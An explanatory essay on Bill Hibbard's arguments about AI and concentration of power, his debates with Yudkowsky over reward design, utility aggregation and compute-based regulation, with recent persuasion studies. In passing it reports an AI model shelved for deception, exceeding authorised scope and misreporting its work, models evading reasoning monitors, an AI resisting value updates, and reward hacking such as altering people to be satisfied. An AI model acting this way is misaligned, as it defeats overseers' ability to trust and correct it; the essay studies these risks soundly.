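# Bill Hibbard on AI, Concentration of Power and Public Regulation

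## What danger does Bill Hibbard see in AI controlled by the wealthy and powerful?

Bill Hibbard (born 1948) is a computer scientist and an Emeritus Senior Scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center. He was the principal author of the open-source visualisation systems VisAD and Vis5D. Vis5D let scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions and time. Since 2001 he has also written about above-human-level AI, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task. Throughout this work, he argues that the largest risks of such AI are political rather than technical.

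Hibbard set out this position in a magazine column in February 2001. He followed it with the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), which has a chapter called "Public Education and Control", and the essay *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He released a second book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, free online in 2014. His later articles mostly call for transparency. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web list of these writings with dates, he also records rejections. The New York Times and The Guardian both turned down a piece on AI as late as May 2023.

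In his early work, Hibbard writes about *reinforcement values*, the rewards that designers build a learning machine to seek. In his later work, he prefers the term *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that an AI can choose the action with the best expected result. *Alignment* is the technical problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, which takes days in some forecasts and decades in others. A fast takeoff worries Hibbard because the people who control the machines might control the world before the public has formed an opinion.

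### Equality among similar minds

The 2005 essay starts from ethics. Hibbard follows Thomas Hobbes in treating morality as a social contract, and observes that the contract has grown more equal over time, as most places have ended slavery, democracies have replaced monarchies, and many states have come to provide schooling and welfare for all. He attributes this to people's social instincts, including a keen ability to spot cheats, and to their roughly equal intelligence.

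Hibbard uses the chess champion Garry Kasparov to illustrate his claim that people are roughly equal in intelligence. By 2005 computers could match the skills that set Kasparov apart from other people, but the skills he shares with everyone were still far beyond them. The differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the level machines may reach.

Machines would end that equality, and Hibbard regards intelligence as the ultimate source of power, the reason humans rule over other species. The 2014 book adds that the most intelligent minds would talk in languages that average people lack the neurons to learn, and that the real discussions about humanity's future would take place in those languages. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard called this "effectively the end of democracy".

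Similar intelligence cannot by itself have produced the historical trend toward equality, because people were about as equal in intelligence under the pharaohs as under universal suffrage. But Hibbard's case can rest on the weaker claim that rulers have always needed other people to work, fight and accept their rule, and that those people were clever enough to bargain. AI could end each of these needs.

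### Omniscience

A person can know about 200 others well, a figure Hibbard takes from the biological literature. Machines have no such limit, and one that knew everybody and understood how they all affect each other would have great power to predict and manipulate markets and politics.

Hibbard illustrates this with a story in the first chapter of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A corporation named Omniscience supplies everyone with an electronic companion, built into a phone-like device, clothes or jewellery. People use it to order food, hear the news, play chess or chat. Every companion connects to one central server, which combines what it learns about each customer into a model of the whole society that shows who is friends with whom, who does business with whom, and how people influence one another. The server can use this model to predict which ideas and products will spread and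 work out how best to promote them. It can do the same for public policies that would favour Omniscience.

A passenger still chooses a self-driving car's destination, but the chief executive cannot direct the server case by case because its social model is too large for any human to follow. The executive finally tells the server to do what is best for the corporation and "Maximize profits." The order doesn't include social norms, so the system will commit any harmful act that increases profits, provided it can calculate a way around the legal consequences.

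The story involves both a technical fault, the badly worded order, and an enormous concentration of influence. A better order would fix the fault but would not reduce the influence. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the danger was the human owners of such servers and their ability to manipulate society, and complained that there had been little concern about this at a major AI conference in January 2015.

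Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, points out that many internet services are free because clients pay to embed persuasive messages in them. Some of these messages promote political positions rather than products. He expects this business model to carry over to talking machines that people keep as intimate companions and from which children learn to speak. Such machines could create extreme peer pressure, and society might split into rival communities with near-uniform opinion inside each.

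In the 2014 book, Hibbard predicted companions of this kind within 15 years. He thought only a small percentage of people would decline them, because they would be so useful.

### Wealth that buys intelligence

Hibbard writes that Bill Gates, Warren Buffett, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama rose from relatively humble beginnings through the quality of their minds, which nobody can yet buy. (Gates and Buffett are weak examples, since Gates's father was a prominent lawyer and Buffett's was a congressman.) Once minds become products, the rich can buy them, first as AI systems and later as enhancements to their own brains. Better minds earn them more money, which they can spend on still better minds. Financial trading is an early example, since traders who profit by using AI mostly do so at other people's expense.

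Hibbard expects this loop to change the distribution of intelligence from a bell curve to a power law. IQ scores today follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 32,000 above 160 and one in a billion above 190. The highest score among eight billion people should therefore be just under 200, or about twice the average.

Under a power law, the share of cases above a given size shrinks by the same factor each time the size doubles. If the mean were the same 100 and each doubling cut the share to a quarter, one mind in 400 would exceed 1,000, and one in 40,000 would exceed 10,000. The largest of eight billion would be near 4.5 million, about 45,000 times the average, while the median would be about 71. Hibbard gives no exponent, so these figures only illustrate the shape of the distribution.

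Hibbard argues for this distribution of intelligence by analogy. The largest trucks, ships, buildings and computers are orders of magnitude above the average size, and he expects the same of minds once people manufacture them. He may be right about hardware, but that does not establish that a thousand times the hardware would give anything like a thousand times the advantage. IQ scores cannot settle the question, because test makers scale them to fit a bell curve.

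In the outcome Hibbard thinks most likely, the most intelligent minds are compassionate and everyone else has enough to live on. Most people spend their time on family, friends, sport and games, with "really great bread and circuses", but they have no say. Hibbard also thinks worse outcomes are possible, including one in which the most intelligent let average humans perish.

### Soldiers and temptation

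Hibbard warned that, in the longer term, intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. A ruler who can't persuade anyone may still use force, but that has always required soldiers, who can refuse. In 2005 Hibbard pointed to Future Combat Systems, a project to automate and network the American battlefield, then estimated to cost $127 billion. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

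Hibbard considers minority rule by force a greater long-run risk of such weapons than killing the wrong people, which debate about them tends to focus on. He expects the weapons to become more precise than human soldiers. Like national security analysts, he judges a threat by capabilities as well as intentions, so a robot army able to stage a coup is a threat even if its leaders have no intention of staging one.

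Hibbard does not assume that those leaders are villains. Hibbard took Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", as a sign that people who seemed decent recognized the temptation they faced. A search company knows what billions of people privately ask about. It can use that knowledge to serve them or to conduct political marketing and social manipulation, and if a competitor starts manipulating people, holding back becomes expensive. In the most extreme case, Hibbard imagines wealthy people who want their own minds to occupy the largest artificial brain and so dominate this region of the universe for millions of years. An owner could also have an AI weigh people's interests by the number of shares they hold.

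Hibbard cites Lord Acton and a few psychology experiments to show that power corrupts. In one experiment, people with social power sought less information about others and stereotyped them more. In another, people in higher social positions showed weaker brain responses to the actions of others. These experiments are weak evidence for a claim about heads of state, and history supports it better. Hibbard's argument hardly depends on them anyway, since competition would push even an incorruptible executive in the same direction.

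### Can a machine talk people round?

Researchers can test manipulation by AI, though not yet a robot coup or a power law of minds, and since 2025 they have done so on a large scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults converse with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the average effect was 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the best combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had started out opposed.

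That is a large effect for conversations that averaged nine minutes. The team gave some models personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons, age, ideology and party, but this added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one. The number of factual claims mattered far more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both results count against a simple version of Hibbard's argument, in which a machine persuades people because it knows them. But a short questionnaire provides far less information about people than Omniscience's server has gathered by listening to its customers for years.

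The British experiments also bear on the loop between wealth and intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times the computing power would add only 1.59 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had tuned them differently after the main training. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, a small open model that could run on a laptop matched the older version of GPT-4o. In persuasion, at least, size matters less than Hibbard's analogy with ships and trucks would suggest, and people without great wealth can catch up.

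Using AI to sway elections is closer to what Hibbard fears. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, as Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but a real manipulator would be unlikely to disclose this.

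People persuade each other too, so to judge how AI persuasion affects power, we should compare it with the best human advocates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, so the advantage seems to come from the volume of claims. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how well they persuaded, and listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

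The effects of a single conversation mostly faded within five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hibbard's companion would talk to its owner every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or weaken it.

Changing people's opinions also does not necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. An owner who wanted to sway an election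 might therefore achieve more by mobilising supporters than by converting opponents.

All these participants were paid for their attention, and it is unclear how many people would sit through a political argument with a chatbot at home. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a survey of 2,144 Americans, some of whom read beforehand that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the opposing party. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive, which is encouraging for anyone who, like Hibbard, puts faith in an informed public.

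These researchers come closest to Hibbard on the question of who gains. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, the companies that build it could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, which would shift power to those companies. They add that cheap persuasion might also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, a possibility Hibbard gives little attention.

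### The advertiser in the conversation

Hibbard's 2017 forecast about money has largely come true. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, while over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI says advertising supports the free tier. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), ad sales ran at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, though sales during a shopping peak are a poor guide to sales for the whole year.

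To choose an advertisement in ChatGPT, a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A separate system writes the answers (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*). So users' conversations with the assistant already influence which advertisements they see, though the assistant does not make the advertiser's pitch in its answers.

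A shopping experiment shows how much that separation matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
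|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

ChatGPT's advertising in 2026 most resembles the chatbot that only showed sponsored titles first, which did not differ significantly from ordinary search. One further instruction to the model raised the figure to 61.2%. Any company that runs an assistant could give that instruction, and a rival's revenue would be a constant reason to do so. This is a commercial form of the temptation Hibbard describes. Discouragingly, the labels did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount, so telling people that a machine has a sponsor may protect them less than the survey on political bias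 suggests.

Choosing an e-book is a small matter, and most of the readers who had kept their book over a $1 bonus still kept it after learning of the trick. Omniscience was also supposed to draw its power from a map of who influences whom, which let it reach a person through friends and colleagues. No experimenter has tried this. In the experiments, a stranger had a few minutes to persuade one listener. They didn't test what a companion could do after years of daily talk, with the listener's friends on the same server.

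## How does this danger relate to the technical problem of alignment?

A corporation or a government can use a powerful AI to dominate people only if the AI does roughly what its owner wants. The danger Hibbard describes therefore grows as alignment improves. The researchers who worried most about alignment in the early 2000s thought Hibbard was focused on the wrong problem, and they argued with him about it on public mailing lists.

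### The argument of May 2003

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It wanted to build a "Friendly AI" that could understand moral improvement as people do. It expected Congress to produce only unworkable rules, and it thought society could do without regulation because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get friendliness right.

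Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. The largest AIs would get their values from the corporations and governments that built them, not from the researchers who worked there. Corporations would design their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would design theirs to pursue political and military power. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas and want them to benefit everybody, but wealthy organisations would get those ideas from the open literature, commission them or buy them. Governments might also seize them, as Hibbard says they did with cryptography in the 1970s. The strongest AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

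Hibbard also saw a political loophole in SIAI's technical guidelines. SIAI wanted an AI to learn its own highest goals, but left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" for the programmers or the AI to define. A wealthy company building an AI could follow the guidelines exactly and still define "good" as whatever served itself.

Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem was people doing it by accident. If the builders did not understand their AI, it would not pursue the profits or power they had in mind, so people who fought over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He argued that the hard part was giving an AI any chosen values at all, and that anyone who could do that could just as well give it values that represented all of humanity.

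Yudkowsky then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making. One was that AI morality is an easy problem, so anyone can make an AI that does anything. Hibbard (2003) denied ever saying that safe AI was easy. Another was that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard replied that we already expect officials to do this for nuclear power. The comparison overstates what officials could do, because engineers in 2003 knew a good deal about what makes a reactor dangerous, while nobody knew how to determine an AI's values from its design.

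Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard assumed that everyone would have much the same theory of AI, so that computing power would decide who was strongest. Hibbard largely accepted this, saying that important algorithms had never stayed secret for long and that powerful organisations would certainly get hold of them. Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would have any settings over which its owners and society had a real conflict of interest, and without them, he wrote, there was "nothing worth voting on". Hibbard answered that an AI built to maximise profits may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory may kill many people.

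Most of this disagreement is about facts. Evidence could show whether people can specify an AI's values, whether an inspector can check them, and how fast the takeoff will be. Yudkowsky granted that if AI did not improve itself explosively, and officials could understand the settings that mattered, he might dismiss the whole matter as ordinary politics. To that extent, he and Hibbard were worried about different kinds of AI.

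Yudkowsky also needed a claim about motives, because someone able to give an AI representative values might choose not to. He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood alignment so deeply would use that understanding for something "so small and mean", and he expected people that clever to find ways to cooperate. This is the weakest step in his reply, because it works only if the person who understands alignment also decides what the AI is for. Hibbard had just argued that the researcher would understand alignment but the employer would decide the AI's purpose.

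By the end of May 2003, Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. On 30 May, Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI. In a note below the critique, Hibbard accused SIAI of "contempt for the democratic process" and compared the debate to arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

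### Smiles and mannequins

Hibbard also made a technical proposal, which fared worse than the political argument. It appeared in the 2001 column, in a passage that Yudkowsky later quoted at the start of the essay *Magical Categories*. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their reinforcement values, so that human happiness rewarded the machine and unhappiness punished it. Hibbard hoped this would give machines "unconditional love for all humans".

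In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug could satisfy such a machine, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. The machine would seem to work well as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

Hibbard replied that this described a stupid machine. An intelligent one predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and it would learn to connect human happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Babies start out loving their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow much richer. He added that he liked the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

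Hibbard had a political reason for holding on to simple, observable values. He thought Yudkowsky's objection would count against any goal defined by observable things, and that giving up on such goals would leave designers free to interpret the AI's purpose as they liked. Regulators need something they can check, but an AI can learn to produce whatever they check for.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled. He also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which one set of learning processes keeps relearning what humans and their happiness look like, and is rewarded when people agree that it has got this right. Another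 set learns how to act, and is rewarded when the first set detects happiness.

Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same title, saw no relevant difference. He argued that the AI is its code, so nobody shows it the code and asks whether the code captures what the programmers meant.

Hibbard then rejected the hard-wired recognition he had proposed in 2001, but kept long-term human happiness as the goal. He also asked for a fairer test case, in which the AI recognises people as accurately as any human, gives the dead the lowest possible score so that it has no reason to kill the unhappy, and puts more weight on misery than on joy. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

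In a message of 15 June, Hibbard quotes a part of the exchange that distinguishes telling two things apart from sorting them the way somebody wants. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a molecular smiley face, since the pixels differ, but sorting them as intended is harder. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked as good, and some cats, dogs and boats, marked as bad. "Human smiles are good" fits every example, and so does "smile shapes are good". The two rules give different answers only when the AI is shown a molecular smiley face, and the examples don't show which rule the trainer intended.

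In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the possible rules an AI could learn for sorting images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule marks each image good or bad, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. An enormous number of these fit any realistic set of examples, so even with a bigger computer, which rule the AI learns still depends on how it generalises.

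Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they do. This is a better reply than Yudkowsky allowed, since an AI could learn what people mean by a word. But it could learn this without being built to want what they mean. An AI that understood perfectly what a human smile is could still wire people's faces into smiles. Yudkowsky pointed out that the 2004 design would reward the AI for manufacturing anything that resembled a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

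Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credits the general point to the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and still calls the smiley-face argument an error, though now a moot one. That seems ungenerous, because an AI that alters people to make them easier to please is very close to the drug in Yudkowsky's 2003 objection. Despite the disagreement, the institute gave Hibbard's replacement design its prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference and made him a research associate that December, according to his list of writings.

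### Whose values, and with what weight?

In the 2014 book, Hibbard stops trying to define happiness and has the AI learn what people value. In the first stage, an agent observes people through assistants that talk with them, and learns a model of the world that includes a model of every person. Its only other task is to report the model. In the second stage, another agent uses the model to choose actions. It judges a possible future by letting the simulated version of each person explore that future and rate it from 0 to 1.

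Write v(d) for the rating that person d gives a future, and n for the number of people. The AI needs a utility function U that turns all the ratings into one number. Hibbard discusses four:

- Equal average (equation 7.11): U = [v(1) + v(2) + ... + v(n)] / n
- Minimum (7.14): U = the smallest of v(1), v(2), ..., v(n)
- Average after a function f (7.15): U = [f(v(1)) + f(v(2)) + ... + f(v(n))] / n
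- Ownership weights (10.2): U = c(1)v(1) + c(2)v(2) + ... + c(n)v(n), where the weights c(d) add up to 1

Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote." He admits there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's satisfaction. But an AI that could not combine people's values could serve only one person, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator.

The idea of using the minimum comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Hibbard thinks it is politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive societies help people other than the least contented. It also fails when somebody dies. If a dead person scores 0, the minimum stays at 0 whatever the AI does. If the AI drops the dead from the calculation, it can raise the minimum by letting the least satisfied person die.

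Hibbard compromises by using a function, f, that always rises, but more and more slowly. The same improvement therefore counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, much as in progressive taxation.

Hibbard takes the ratings from people as they are now, because if the AI went by how people would feel in the future, it could raise U by altering them. His 2001 proposal made this error. Someone today who explores a future full of people made content by surgery will presumably give it a low rating, so the surgery would not raise U. Creating new, easily pleased people would not raise it either, because only people alive now give ratings.

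Values learned once would go out of date, and Hibbard doesn't want a world run on old prejudices, so the AI must relearn values periodically. But an AI maximising its current values has a reason to block an update to them. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard proposes to remove this conflict with agents that include such updates in the value they learn to predict.

These measures stop the AI from tampering with the people on the list, but an owner can still tamper with the list itself. The designers decide who is on it and how much weight each person gets, which they could base on shareholding. Hibbard observes that a private system might include only its owners, and in the extreme case the list would contain just one person.

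A small example shows how much depends on this. Five people, one of whom owns the AI, rate three possible futures:

| Future | Owner | Three others, each | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In A, four people do well and one does terribly. In B, everyone does equally well, but the average is a little lower than in A. C suits the owner. Let f be the square root, and let the ownership weights be 0.8 for the owner and 0.05 for each of the others.

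| Utility function | A | B | C | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.36 | A |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.20 | B |
| Average after f | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.558 | B |
| Ownership weights | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.84 | C |

The AI is equally well aligned in every row, since it has understood all five people perfectly, predicted the futures correctly and done what its designers intended. If the others share the remaining weight equally, the owner needs only about 54% of the total for C to win. Putting the square root f back in doesn't protect the others once the weights are unequal. The scores are then 0.811, 0.748 and 0.889, and C still wins.

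This is the strongest form of Hibbard's case against Yudkowsky's 2003 reply. Yudkowsky was right that whoever can build the last row can build the others, but the owner gets 1.0 from the last row and at most 0.7 from the others.

### The price of being counted

To rate futures on everyone's behalf, the AI must know every person well enough to predict what they would think of any conceivable outcome. This requires much the same knowledge as the Omniscience server. Hibbard calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts.

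Hibbard's defence is that companies and police forces will probably gather such data anyway, so it should be used to serve everybody. People would consent to the AI modelling them, and in return it would count their values. They could opt out in part or altogether. Someone who refused a personal assistant but let the AI observe them would still have their values counted, though the AI might model them less accurately. Someone who refused the modelling as well would have no direct influence on what the AI did, and could rely only on other people's compassion. This is a harsh bargain, because anyone who wanted full privacy would have to give up something like a vote.

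The worse problem is that the AI's model of everybody is just as useful after someone changes the weights to favor some people over others. Hibbard notes that an AI serving one person would have an incentive to watch everyone else in order to serve that person better. A public project that built a fair system would therefore have completed most of the work needed to build an unfair one.

Hibbard's equations describe what the public might demand of an AI but not how the public could get it, and nothing in them makes an owner choose equal weights. He admitted to Muehlhauser that the connection between the book's technical chapters and its chapter on politics "is weak". He thought there would probably be many AI systems with conflicting utility functions, and he could not predict how such a society would work.

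### Will the technical problem be solved?

Hibbard opens the political chapter by saying he believes researchers will solve the technical problems of ethical AI, so he ranks the political risks above the technical ones. If they don't solve them, the ranking is doubtful, because an owner would have to control an AI to rule others with it.

The alignment problem was clearly still unsolved in 2026. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was worse than its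 predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. One of the richest laboratories in the world had therefore built a newer model that was harder to trust in the ways that matter to an owner.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model, which it released, was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used the time partly to strengthen alignment training. Companies in 2026 seem to manage alignment from one model to the next, with setbacks. None of these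 tests involved AI above human level, where mistakes would be much harder to correct.

So Yudkowsky was right to worry about accidents, and Hibbard was too confident in ranking them below political dangers. But political pressure can also cause accidents. Hibbard warns in the 2014 book that corporations or nations close to building a superintelligent AI may cut corners on its ethics to have one at all. OpenAI deserves credit for holding its model back, but it chose the standard, judged for itself whether the model met it, and confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

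## What regulation did Hibbard propose, and could it work?

Hibbard did not think a company should judge its own AI. On 26 May 2003, in the mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, he said a government could ban AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it.

The computer scientist Bill Joy had called for a ban in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Hibbard thought a ban was politically unlikely, because AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work, and nobody could say at what point to stop. He also thought it was technically impossible, because outlaw AIs would become easier to build as technology matured, and only a worldwide halt to progress would prevent them. In 2005 he added that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting dangerous technology that others had hidden, so a country that banned them would lose its best way of finding it.

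SIAI and most members of the mailing list wanted no regulation, but Hibbard expected voters to reject that. Hibbard argued that science fiction had taught people to fear intelligent machines, and that once real ones surprised them, they would not accept unregulated AI any more than they would accept unregulated nuclear power. Hibbard also put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe "close to 1.0", because wealthy institutions have selfish motives, and even a well-meaning one might compromise safety for a mildly selfish reason. Selfish motives make a bad outcome more likely, but Hibbard gave no reason to think it nearly certain.

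Hibbard saw regulation as the least bad option. He didn't want it yet, because nothing under development in 2003 came close to real intelligence and rules would only have hindered research.

### The draft rule of 29 May 2003

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to people who called for regulation was to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. The singularity is the point when machines design ever more intelligent machines and progress becomes explosive. Yudkowsky said nobody had yet met the challenge. Hibbard tried three days later, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement.

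The rule covers any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognises happiness.

Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, or a million billion. It had to be high enough to exclude ordinary computing and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. The owner of a harmless learning program that needed more speed could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how the owner used the machine. Courts would settle disputes.

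The demand for happiness is the worst part of Hibbard's proposal. It would have written into law the goal that Yudkowsky attacked with his mannequins and that Hibbard abandoned in 2012. If a legislature picks one goal for every designer and picks wrongly, every designer must build for the wrong goal. But the speed limit and the enforcement do not depend on that goal, so a legislature could keep them and require something else.

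Hibbard offered a strict and a milder form of enforcement. In the strict form, only a government project could build learning machines above N. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with private contractors and several competing designs, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of each design. Hibbard could imagine its budget being on the scale of American defence spending or larger, at a time when that spending was $400 billion a year. In the milder form, the government would also license outside projects and embed inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that the design complied.

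To find outlaws, Hibbard would start with the chip factories, which are few. The government could require a control in every chip faster than N/M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000. The chip would detect when it was working with many others on one tightly coupled problem and stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also ban the open sale of such chips and allow them only in inspected server centres. Police would watch expert designers and recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many people and some of them take bribes or start feuds. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above N, with an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

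### Working the numbers

If M is 1,000, the limit for a single chip is 10^12 operations per second, and a thousand chips at that limit add up to N. If M is 10,000, the limit drops to 10^11.

Hibbard thought machine intelligence would almost certainly first appear in a facility like the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that filled a large hall. It was then the fastest computer in the world, but its speed of 4 × 10^13 operations per second was only a twenty-fifth of N. The rule would therefore have applied to nobody in 2003, as Hibbard intended.

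Hibbard's proposed regulation would now apply to almost everyone in the AI business. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers commonly use, so one chip reaches N. The Earth Simulator's figure is for more precise 64-bit arithmetic, but the H100 roughly matches the whole machine at that too.

The limit on single chips would cause more trouble. Apple rates the AI processor in its iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, 35 times the limit of 10^12 operations per second. Shops could not sell the phone under the ban on open sales. Hibbard expected 10^12 to be plenty for pictures and sound at home, and had read that chip technology would stop improving at about that speed.

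10^15 has held up quite well as a guess about the brain. In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith judged that this speed is more likely than not enough to match a brain's abilities, given the right software. But a single H100 reaches about that speed, and nobody has a superintelligence running on one. So many harmless machines are this fast that the figure can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

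The European Union's AI Act uses a different compute threshold. It counts the total number of operations that go into training a model. Above 10^25, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. For a machine running at exactly N, the time needed to reach that total is

10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years.

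Ten thousand such machines running at full speed would reach the European threshold in under twelve days. The threshold therefore covers large clusters but not single chips, which is much closer to what Hibbard wanted.

However, a threshold on total training computation would let a company train a model just below the limit and then run it on a million chips to talk to everyone at once, as Omniscience does. Hibbard's limit looks better here because it applies to the machine, whatever its owner is using it for. Yet a company might escape Hibbard's limit by freezing the model after training and arguing that its responses no longer change over time and the machine no longer learns.

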